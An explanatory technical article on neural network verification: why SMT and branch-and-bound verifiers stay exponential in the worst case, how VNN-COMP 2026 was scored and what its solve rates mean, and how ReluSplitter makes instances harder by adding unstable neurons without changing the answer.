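PICID is built much like a general-purpose SMT solver. An unmodified SAT solver, CaDiCaL, runs the search through a standard interface, and Marabou is the theory solver for linear arithmetic. Each unsat answer comes with a proof in a format that SMT solvers share, and over 99% of these proofs passed an independent checker. Unlike general-purpose SMT solvers, PICID creates Boolean variables only for the ReLU phases, and the theory solver handles all other constraints internally.

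NeuralSAT has the same structure with a different theory solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes it as a DPLL(T) solver with clause learning, whose theory solver combines abstraction (relaxed bounds) with Gurobi for linear programs. The incremental version of Marabou is a hybrid in which an ordinary branch-and-bound search makes the decisions and a SAT solver only checks inherited clauses.

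α,β-CROWN has no SAT solver and is a branch-and-bound program. Its BICCOS cuts carry the same information as learned clauses, though, and they also restrict fractional values, which a clause cannot do. Isac and colleagues observe that most modern verifiers either mix Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them so strictly that little information passes between them.

### Why the worst case remains exponential

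Bound propagation and linear programming take polynomial time per subproblem. If their bounds were always tight enough to leave only polynomially many subproblems, verification would take polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. With an exact bound, the solver would need no splits, but computing that bound is the original problem, so the solver would spend exponential time on a single node instead of across the tree.

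A learned clause with k neurons excludes one in 2^k combinations of phases. To prove a query unsatisfiable, the clauses from all the failed branches must together exclude every combination. If every contradiction involves at least k neurons, the solver needs at least 2^k clauses, which is 1,024 for k = 10 and about a trillion for k = 40. Short clauses exist only if small groups of neurons already conflict, which depends on the network and the property.

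Perfect branching would not be enough either. In the calculation with 100 unstable neurons, every split settled five neurons in both branches, but the tree still had 2^(n/5) leaves for n neurons. A finished search tree with a proof at each leaf is evidence for unsat that a program can check in time polynomial in its length. If the best splits always kept the tree small, every unsat query would have short evidence. This would imply NP = coNP, meaning that "no" answers to all NP problems also have short evidence, which most researchers consider unlikely.

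## The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 its organizers ran 13 verifiers on 3,618 instances and presented the results in Lisbon in July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances in the main track within time limits ranging from seconds to about twenty minutes. Interpreting that percentage requires knowing how the organizers scored the tools and how the instances were selected.

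### Rules and scoring

Each team chooses one of three equally priced types of rented machine, some with more processors and some with a graphics processor. The organizers then run every tool with parameters set by its developers, which may differ between benchmarks. The NNV team, for example, adapts its method to each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark are supposed to total at most six hours, but Ladner and colleagues list two with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores 0. There is no bonus for speed. The organizers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scaled scores. The smallest benchmark in the main track has 12 instances and the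 largest has 1,080, but both have the same weight in the final score.

One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones. A tool that guesses correctly with probability p gains points on average only if 10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, or p > 93.75%.

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organizers check the claim by running the network on that input, with a small tolerance for rounding. A tool therefore receives no penalty for a wrong "unsat" if no other tool finds a violation.

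A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 with 245 instances.

### Results

The table shows the top five tools in the regular track and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth.

| Verifier | Score (out of 2,400) | Solved | Share of 3,373 | Sat | Unsat | Penalties |
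|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

One published table lists 25 benchmarks for Vibecheck, but the regular track has only 24. Its results on those 24 add up to exactly 3,108, so 3,373 is the right denominator and the 25 is probably a counting error.

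Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". Vibecheck solved 98% as many instances as α,β-CROWN, which a much larger team has developed over several years. A small team can therefore approach the best solve rate largely by reimplementing published methods.

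NeuralSAT missed third place because of penalties. It received 86 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, which reduced its score there to 0. If those 86 answers had counted as unanswered, its total would have been 1,814.7, about one point more than PyRAT's. The organizers penalize wrong verdicts, but also "sat" answers without a valid counterexample, even when the verdict is right. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties and finished with a score of 0, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

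α,β-CROWN also came first in the two previous years. NeuralSAT was eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Marabou came third in 2024 according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and did not take part in the next two competitions. Of the SMT-based verifiers discussed so far, this leaves only NeuralSAT in the 2026 competition.

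These rankings are weak evidence of progress, because the competing tools and the benchmarks changed between the two years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks, while the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

### The aircraft queries, nine years later

The ACAS Xu benchmark allows a more direct comparison with earlier results. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit.

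The competition's list of running times identifies instances only by number, but the pattern of answers matches the order of the ten properties. Assuming the instances follow that order, Vibecheck solved property 6 in 8.4 seconds and PyRAT in 10.3 seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex. Vibecheck was about 21,000 times as fast as Reluplex, partly because of newer hardware. Reluplex timed out on property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds, so the answer is sat.

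On property 1, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it settled and timed out on four. Vibecheck took between 3.3 and 5.4 seconds on each of the 45 networks, so the large differences between networks nearly disappeared for that solver. On the same 45 queries, nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds, and ACT took between 1 and 99. The variation in difficulty that Katz and colleagues saw was therefore partly due to Reluplex.

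How hard an instance is also depends on the solver. On one satisfiable instance, the verifier Bright found a violation in 0.35 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 0.47. ACT took 76 seconds, and NeuralSAT found none before the time limit, although it solved more of the benchmark than Bright or ACT.

The extended track has two variants of the ACAS Xu benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu, with 50 instances each. α,β-CROWN solved all 100, proving 46 of the properties in isomorphic_acasxu and finding a violation in every instance of monotonic_acasxu. If these queries contain two copies of an aircraft network, as their names suggest, verifiers can now prove or disprove properties of a kind that Reluplex could prove only for small networks.

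### How much of the set needs a search

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It first looks for a violation with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the violation while keeping it inside the allowed region. If this fails, it computes bounds with linear bound propagation and adjusts their slopes once more. If the bounds don't prove the property, it returns "unknown" instead of splitting the problem into subproblems.

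SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Most violations in the set are therefore easy to find, and the search matters mainly for proofs.

This comparison overstates the need for search in one respect. SuperSimple solved nothing on eight of the benchmarks, and on at least one of them it probably failed to process the networks or the properties. That benchmark contains networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. SobolBox, which only samples and optimizes inputs, found all 17 of its violations, and an attack guided by gradients should find at least some of them. On the 16 benchmarks where it solved something, SuperSimple produced 34% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN.

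Of SuperSimple's 544 proofs, 31 are doubtful. All 31 are from a benchmark of networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, on which SuperSimple also received all 14 of its penalties. Excluding these proofs, it solved 1,520 instances, or 45% of the regular track, so at most 55% of the instances need a search. The true share is lower if SuperSimple failed on some instances for technical reasons, or if tighter bounds would have solved some of them without splitting.

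The share also varies widely between benchmarks. On a malware classifier with up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck. On the image sets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved none of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively. More than half of the instances that SuperSimple solved come from safeNLP. Without that benchmark, its solve rate falls from 46% to 32%, while α,β-CROWN's falls from 94% to 91%.

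### Network size and difficulty

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Vision transformers are image classifiers that use attention, the mechanism behind large language models. Two in the competition, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, were about 1/2,000 the size of VGG-16 but much harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of their 200 instances. The table lists five other benchmarks.

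| Benchmark | Parameters | Limit per instance | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 100% | 89% | 83% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 89% | 89% | 55% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 80% | 49% | 2% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
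| safeNLP | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | about 27 s | 80 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The last row, LSNC-ReLU, is perhaps the most surprising. This benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone, and its network is listed with 275 parameters and six inputs. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 unsatisfiable instances. PyRAT proved none of them and found violations in eight other instances, yet it proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16.

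Other differences between the benchmarks also affect these rates. A VGG-16 instance gets twelve times as long as a vision-transformer instance. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons may be stable. LSNC-ReLU, by contrast, tests a system's stability over a whole region of states. Its properties cover rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where the function V should decrease as the system moves towards its target.

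Vision transformers also contain operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU, such as softmax and products of two variables, and splitting never makes their relaxation exact. The traffic-sign networks replace each activation by its sign, so their activations jump between −1 and 1. On these networks, α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 36 instances it solved, and no tool proved any property.

Network size still matters. Each step of bound propagation takes longer on a large network, and most of the tools solved no VGG-16 instances. But the number of parameters mainly affects how long each subproblem takes, while the number of subproblems depends on the region, the activations and the property.

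No competition benchmark so far has required proving a property of a large language model. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, two of whom form the NeuralSAT team, published *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a verifier uses to enclose the values a layer can take, and the word "towards" suggests that the work is at an early stage. Judging from the competition, attention may be a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. The two vision transformers have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with a simpler one to make verification easier.

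### safeNLP, a benchmark generated from text

With 1,080 instances, safeNLP makes up 32% of the regular track. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Tanvi Dinkar proposed it because verification research had mostly dealt with images. Each instance comes from one sentence:

1. The sentence belongs to one of two datasets. One concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots.
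2. A program produces variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words, and the language model Vicuna rephrases the whole sentence.
3. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns every variant into a vector, and the benchmark works with 30 dimensions.
4. The smallest box that contains all these vectors becomes the input region.
5. The property requires a small classifier to label every point in the box as positive.

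Each dataset has its own classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The two language models run beforehand, and the verifier analyzes only the classifier. The robustness query is like those on images, except that the box has a different width in each dimension and follows the variation in the text.

This procedure goes back to ANTONIO, a pipeline that Casadio and colleagues presented in 2023 for generating verification benchmarks from text. Researchers can create a new benchmark by replacing the pipeline's dataset, rewording method or language model. Guy Katz, the first author of the Reluplex paper, co-wrote the larger 2024 study that developed the approach into a general method. He also co-wrote a 2022 paper on training networks to be robust on chosen input regions, which the safeNLP proposers cite as a model for their own training.

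Of the 1,080 properties, 662 are false, although the proposers had trained both classifiers against attacks within such boxes. A violation here is a vector, and Sentence-BERT may not map any sentence to it. A proof covers every variant whose vector lies in the box, including ones that nobody generated.

SuperSimple found all 662 violations and proved 161 of the 418 true properties. Bright, which does split, proved 278. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 418. So even with only 128 ReLUs, many proofs need a good search to finish within 20 seconds.

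### How instances get into the set

The proposers of safeNLP chose their instances at random. Others first ran a verifier or an attack and kept only the instances it could not settle.

For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which PGD found a violation in 1,000 attempts and every image that plain bound propagation could verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team also removed the images that plain bound propagation could verify, but kept some with known violations, which make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances. This selection largely explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on these three benchmarks.

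For a power-grid benchmark, the perturbation size and the threshold in the property were instead adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer easily found a violation. This moves the instances towards the boundary between true and false properties, where proofs may take more work.

The six-hour budget also determines which instances enter the set. The safeNLP proposers had more boxes than they could use, and 1,080 instances with 20 seconds each fill the six hours exactly. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances with 480 seconds each, also six hours in total. For one family of randomly generated networks, a script calculates how many to include from the chosen time limit. A benchmark can therefore have many instances with short limits or a few with long ones, so the set cannot contain many instances that take an hour.

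Participants then vote on which benchmarks go in the regular track. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. An overview table for 2026 still uses these numbers, but its labels show that seven of the nine extended benchmarks have since moved to the regular track, along with one new benchmark of certified image classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved 2,615 of 2,709 instances (97%) on the 16 older benchmarks and 549 of 664 (83%) on the eight additions. The 2026 vote therefore lowered its overall solve rate by about three percentage points, with no change in any verifier.

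Participants propose many of the benchmarks, too. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24, which contain 1,006 instances. Its own solve rate is lower there than elsewhere, but PyRAT's falls much further:

| Verifier | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team | The other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 85% | 97% |
| Vibecheck | 82% | 96% |
| PyRAT | 54% | 90% |

Vibecheck comes from a different team and does nearly as well as α,β-CROWN on these seven. So any bias in the seven seems to favour a type of method, bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor, rather than one program.

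When the proposers filter out instances with known violations, a tool that wrongly answers "unsat" is less likely to be caught and penalized. ACT, which solved fewer than half of the instances overall, claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It got the full score because no tool found a violation. ACT may have an effective method for these networks, but on another benchmark, it received penalties on seven of the eight satisfiable instances. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision-transformer set may not reveal soundness errors.

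Such errors have occurred before. Brix and colleagues report in a footnote that the 2024 competition version of Marabou could report vision-transformer properties as proved on instances where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem, and the Marabou team traced it to the part of the computation that used Gurobi.

A tool can earn points for "unsat" without proving anything. SobolBox, for example, searches for a network's extreme outputs and answers "unsat" if none of them violates the property, a method its author describes as unsound. The organizers credited it with 204 such answers and imposed only two penalties. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN got credit for proving 34 of the 50 instances in a cruise control benchmark, and Vibecheck got credit for refuting 17. At least one instance therefore counted as solved with both answers, which the tolerance for rounding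 permits.

### What a solve rate estimates

A solve rate is the share of a set of instances that one tool answers within the time limits with particular settings and hardware. It also estimates the tool's chance of solving a new instance if that instance comes from the same source and was selected in the same way.

safeNLP comes closest to this ideal. Suppose that a random query from the same pool has a probability q of taking α,β-CROWN longer than 20 seconds. The chance that 1,080 independent queries all finish in time is (1 − q)^1080, and this drops below 5% once q exceeds 0.28%. A failure rate above 0.28% is therefore unlikely for other boxes from the same two datasets and networks. The calculation does not carry over to a third dataset or a deeper classifier, even if ANTONIO generates the queries in the same way.

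The solve rate on a filtered benchmark covers only the instances the filter kept. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances. If the filter removed a share f of all images, and α,β-CROWN would have solved all of the removed ones, its rate on all images would be f + 0.8(1 − f), which is 90% if the filter removed half of the images and 96% if it removed four fifths. The benchmark rate would then be too low an estimate for someone who wants to verify the same networks on ordinary images.

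The competition results can also be too optimistic. Most of the benchmarks have appeared in earlier competitions, so developers could tune their tools to them over several years. Someone who applies a verifier to a new kind of network has no such tuned settings, and Kaulen designed SuperSimple partly to indicate what a non-expert can expect. SuperSimple's 46% is far below the winner's 94%, although neither figure is a direct estimate for a new user.

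The overall figure of 94% is an average over very different benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it did not solve, 190 belong to five image-classifier benchmarks. The average would mislead both a user with a query about an aircraft controller and one with a query about a vision transformer.

A solve rate also doesn't show how long the unsolved instances would take. On TinyImageNet, where the time limit is 100 seconds, Vibecheck typically took 2 to 17 seconds to find a violation and about 11 to 39 seconds to complete a proof. It left 22 of the 200 instances unsolved. Since hardly any proof finished in the last 60 seconds, a limit of 200 seconds might not have added many more, and the recorded times don't show whether an unsolved instance needs three minutes or three years.

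## Making an instance harder without changing its answer

Two competition benchmarks usually differ in network, input region and property, so a gap between their solve rates can have many causes. A cleaner comparison keeps the function, region and property fixed and changes only how the network computes the function. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, do this with a program called ReluSplitter. It rewrites an instance's network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but can increase verification time more than a hundredfold.

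### One stable neuron as two unstable ones

Take a neuron whose input z lies between 1 and 3. It is stably active, so it outputs z. The same value equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

For z = 2.6 this gives 2 + 0.6 − 0, and for z = 1.4 it gives 2 + 0 − 0.6. The inputs of both new ReLUs range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable.

When a verifier relaxes each ReLU with its own triangle, the outputs of the two ReLUs can vary independently. At z = 2, both ReLUs output 0, but each triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The relaxed expression can therefore take any value from 1.5 to 2.5, while the true value is 2.

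Interval arithmetic loses nothing here. Each new ReLU lies in [0, 1], so the whole expression lies in [1, 3], as before. The damage shows up when the output also depends on z through another neuron. Consider a network that computes

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for x in [1, 3], with the property that y stays below 1.25. Both neurons are stably active, so a verifier that keeps track of x finds y = 1 immediately. If ReLU(x) is rewritten as above, the relaxation allows it to be as low as 1.5 at x = 2, so y can reach 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the verifier has to split. One split is enough, because x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 2 each settle the phases of both new neurons.

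### The general construction

ReluSplitter replaces a neuron with input z = w·x + b by three neurons:

- n₁ = ReLU(s₁(z − τ)), with s₁ > 0
- n₂ = ReLU(s₂(z − τ)), with s₂ < 0
- n₃ = ReLU(n₁/s₁ + n₂/s₂ + τ)

n₁ and n₂ are in the original layer, and n₃ is in a new layer after it. If z is above τ, n₂ is 0 and n₁/s₁ is z − τ, so n₃ receives z. If z is below τ, n₁ is 0 and n₂/s₂ is z − τ, so n₃ again receives z. If z equals τ, both n₁ and n₂ are 0 and n₃ receives τ, which equals z. So n₃ always outputs ReLU(z), whatever the values of s₁, s₂ and τ. n₁ and n₂ are unstable whenever τ lies strictly between the limits of z.

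ReluSplitter adds one new layer for all the neurons it splits in a given layer. The outputs of the neurons it doesn't split must also pass through the new layer, so each of these neurons gets a forwarding neuron with a single weight of 1. The forwarding neuron's ReLU doesn't change the value it receives, because that value is never negative.

Li and Nguyen's example has two inputs, x₁ in [1, 4] and x₂ in [1, 2], and three hidden neurons. One neuron computes ReLU(z), where z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 lies between 3 and 7. With τ = 4.5, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, ReluSplitter splits this neuron into two, with inputs in [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5]. The number of unstable neurons rises from two to four, and Li and Nguyen say the number of possible branches rises from 2² to 2⁴. The 2⁴ is an upper limit, because the two new neurons are never active together and are both inactive only where z is exactly 4.5. The pair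 therefore only doubles the number of branches.

### Which neurons to split, and where

By default, ReluSplitter splits stably active neurons. Li and Nguyen write that these usually matter more to the property than stably inactive ones, yet cause no branching in the original network. Splitting a stably inactive neuron would also do little to make the instance harder. If z lies in [−3, −1] and τ = −2, interval arithmetic still bounds the input of n₃ between −3 and −1, so the verifier can determine that n₃ outputs 0 and ignore the two unstable neurons that feed it.

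For a stable neuron, the program picks τ at random between the limits l and u of z. The largest error of the triangle relaxation is (τ − l)(u − τ)/(u − l). This error peaks at (u − l)/4 when τ is the midpoint and averages (u − l)/6 when τ is random, so always choosing the midpoint would loosen the relaxation more. The program also picks the scaling factors at random, within a range that avoids large rounding errors. Li and Nguyen expect scaling to make some kinds of relaxation less accurate. Scaling does not affect the triangle relaxation, because s₁ stretches the triangle and n₃ then divides by s₁.

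Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, need a variant of this method. They apply one filter, a small set of weights with a single bias, at every position of the image. ReluSplitter therefore has to replace the whole filter with two and recombine their outputs at each position. All positions share one τ, which may not destabilize them all. Suppose the filter's input has the limits [1, 3], [2, 5], [2.5, 4] and [6, 8] at four positions. A τ between 2.5 and 3 destabilizes the first three and leaves the fourth stable. ReluSplitter searches for the range of τ that destabilizes the most positions and picks a value inside it.

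### Slowdowns on four benchmarks

Li and Nguyen took their seed instances from four older competition benchmarks: 156 from ACAS Xu, 41 from MNIST_FC (digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer), 86 from Oval21 and 67 from SRI ResNet. The last two contain convolutional networks for small colour images. They kept only instances that the verifiers solved within 60 seconds for ACAS Xu and 120 seconds for the others. They then rewrote the first ReLU layer and tripled the time limit.

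A rewritten network is also larger, and the added size alone increases solving time. As a control, Li and Nguyen built a second version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. It uses the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(sz) + ReLU((1 − s)z) for s between 0 and 1, in which both new neurons are stable whenever the old one was. They ran every instance with five random seeds and took the median time. The table shows these medians as multiples of the original instance's.

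| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 | 56.59 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.72 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.91 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 149.78 |
| MNIST_FC | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 20.04 |
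| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 66.16 |
| MNIST_FC | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 54.66 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 | 26.16 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 | 45.52 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 | 186.23 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 | 79.40 |

The means are far above the medians. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST_FC, half of the instances took at most 10% longer, while one took 150 times as long. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to trivial instances, where loading libraries and reading files take most of the time. The time limit also caps the slowdown that can be measured. An MNIST_FC instance that originally took 60 seconds can have a measured time at most 6 times as long, because the verifier stops after 360 seconds.

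The number of lost instances avoids this problem. All four verifiers solved the 41 original MNIST_FC instances. On the rewritten ones, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, nnenum timed out on 1, α,β-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13. The order was different on Oval21, where NeuralSAT timed out on many instances that α,β-CROWN solved. These two verifiers compute bounds with the same library, so Li and Nguyen suggest that the verifiers' different branching strategies may explain the difference. Li and Nguyen also used a 20-minute limit to rerun 55 rewritten instances from Oval21 and SRI ResNet on which one of these two verifiers had timed out. Only 7 were solved, although every original had taken less than two minutes.

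The aircraft networks were affected least, probably because they have only five inputs. The hyperplane where a stable first-layer neuron changes phase doesn't cross the input region, and the rewrite in effect moves it inside. With five inputs, these hyperplanes still cut the region into relatively few pieces, whereas k hyperplanes in the 784-dimensional space of digit images can create up to 2^k. α,β-CROWN also benefits because it can split the input box as well as neurons, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Cutting a five-dimensional box into smaller boxes eventually stabilizes most neurons, however many there are.

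The control is less convincing on SRI ResNet, where α,β-CROWN timed out on some control instances although it solved both the original and the rewritten version quickly. So about half of its average slowdown on this benchmark also occurred in the control, which adds no instability. Marabou solved the larger control versions of MNIST_FC faster than the originals. Li and Nguyen suggest that the new layers happen to suit its heuristics.

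The rewritten instances can also reveal bugs. Equivalent networks must get the same verdict, so a verifier that answers sat for one and unsat for the other has made an error, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Li and Nguyen found no such conflict, but nnenum crashed on some of the rewritten instances. Equivalence doesn't guarantee a correct label, because if a verifier wrongly proved the original, the rewritten instance gets the same wrong label. The equivalence is also exact only for real numbers, so rounding could change the answer for a property that barely holds.

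### Results in two competitions

ReluSplitter instances were in the extended track in 2025 and the regular track in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, Oval21 and CIFAR Biasfield as the sources of the seeds. The benchmark contains original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones get three times the time limit. The percentages published for 2025 imply 220 instances, compared with 120 in 2026.

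| Verifier | Solved in 2025 (of 220) | Solved in 2026 (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 (78%) | 120 (100%) |
| Vibecheck | – | 120 (100%) |
| NeuralSAT | – | 108 (90%) |
| ACT | – | 108 (90%) |
| PyRAT | 77 (35%) | 94 (78%) |
| Bright | – | 82 (68%) |
| NNV | 4 (2%) | 57 (48%) |
| SuperSimple | – | 52 (43%) |
| nnenum | 24 (11%) | – |

The higher rates in 2026 do not measure progress, because the set of instances changed. NeuralSAT, whose team includes Nguyen, does not appear in the 2025 results for this benchmark.

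Li and Nguyen designed the tool because the competition called for benchmarks that some tools can solve but that are not easy for all of them. By that standard, the 2026 set distinguishes well among mid-ranked tools but no longer distinguishes between the top two.

Of the 120 instances, 24 are satisfiable, and SuperSimple found all 24 violations without branching. The rewrite shouldn't make violations much harder to find, because an attack such as PGD uses only the network's outputs and gradients, which are the same in both versions except for the gradient at the isolated points where z = τ. The rewrite makes proofs harder because they depend on the relaxation. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties, and some of those 28 may belong to original networks.

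### Earlier ways of changing the difficulty

Xu, Shriver, Dwyer and Elbaum had already generated benchmarks from seed instances in 2020 with a tool called GDVB, which systematically varies a network's architecture to show how each change affects a verifier. According to Li and Nguyen, GDVB builds on R4V, an earlier tool that shrinks a network to make it easier to verify. Both use distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an old one. Distillation needs training data and computing time, whereas ReluSplitter rewrites a network in less than five seconds. A distilled network also computes a slightly different function, so its correct answer may differ from the seed's and is often unknown. If it takes longer to verify, the cause may be either the new architecture or the new function.

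Xiao and colleagues changed the number of unstable neurons in the opposite direction in 2018. For a neuron with input limits l and u, they added the term

−tanh(1 + lu)

to the quantity that training minimizes. The product lu is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a clearly stable one. With the limits [−1, 1], the term is 0, and with [1, 3] it is almost −1, its lowest value, so training favours stable neurons. Their digit classifier with this term was much faster to verify than the one without it, but the two classifiers computed different functions. Training for stability thus shows that networks for the same task can differ greatly in cost. ReluSplitter shows it for networks that compute the same function.

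### Cost depends on how the network is written

The difference can be exponential. Take k inputs x₁ to x_k, each in [1, 3], and let the network add up k copies of the earlier example:

y = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ + 1) − ReLU(xᵢ)].

Each term equals 1, so y = k. The property to prove is y < k + 0.25. Before the rewrite, every neuron is stable, so a verifier proves the property without a split. Rewriting every ReLU(xᵢ) with τ = 2 adds an error of up to 0.5 per neuron, and each split removes the error of only one neuron. After j splits the bound is k + 0.5(k − j), which is below k + 0.25 only when j = k. A plain branch-and-bound search with the triangle relaxation therefore needs 2^k leaves, or about a million for k = 20.

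The time needed to answer a query therefore depends on the weights and layers used to compute the function, as well as on the function, the region and the property. It also depends on the verifier. On the aircraft queries, the same rewrite multiplied Marabou's time by up to 57 and α,β-CROWN's by at most 1.5. A statement such as "this property is hard to verify" is incomplete unless it specifies the network file and the solver.

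The number of unstable neurons also depends on how a network is written. It can grow without limit while the network's behaviour stays the same, because ReluSplitter can be applied to its own output.

### Could a verifier undo the rewrite?

For this construction, it probably could. The weights and bias of n₂ are a negative multiple of those of n₁, so a program can scale every neuron's weights to the same length and look for opposites. It can then use the identity

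a·ReLU(t) + b·ReLU(−t) = a·t + (a + b)·ReLU(−t),

which turns any such pair into a linear term and a single ReLU. In ReluSplitter's networks a + b = 0, so the ReLU disappears and the original neuron returns. This takes little time compared with a search. The main complication is rounding. Multiplying by s₁ and s₂ rounds each weight separately, so the two sets of weights may only be approximately opposite. A sound verifier would have to account for the small error that it introduces by treating them as exact opposites.

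A verifier can also leave the network unchanged and add the equation n₁/s₁ + n₂/s₂ = z − τ to its relaxation, which removes the extra looseness. Alternatively, it can limit the added difficulty during the search. After a split on n₁, the optimizer in Duong and colleagues' verifier VeriStable would show that n₂ is stable too. Layer-by-layer interval arithmetic can miss this, because a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3.5 may not tighten the bounds on either input alone.

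Li and Nguyen don't test any such countermeasure, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown would remain with one. If verifiers filtered out opposite neurons, the benchmark would lose its value until someone found a less recognizable rewrite.

However, no fast preprocessing step can reduce every network to its simplest equivalent unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network f has an input x with f(x) > 0. If we apply a ReLU to the output of f, the new network is 0 everywhere exactly when no such input exists. A program that always found the simplest equivalent network would have to detect this case, which would solve the original verification problem.

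### How closely the instances resemble trained networks

The rewritten networks still compute the same functions as the trained networks, and their properties concern ordinary images or aircraft encounters, so these instances are closer to practice than those built from 3-SAT formulas.

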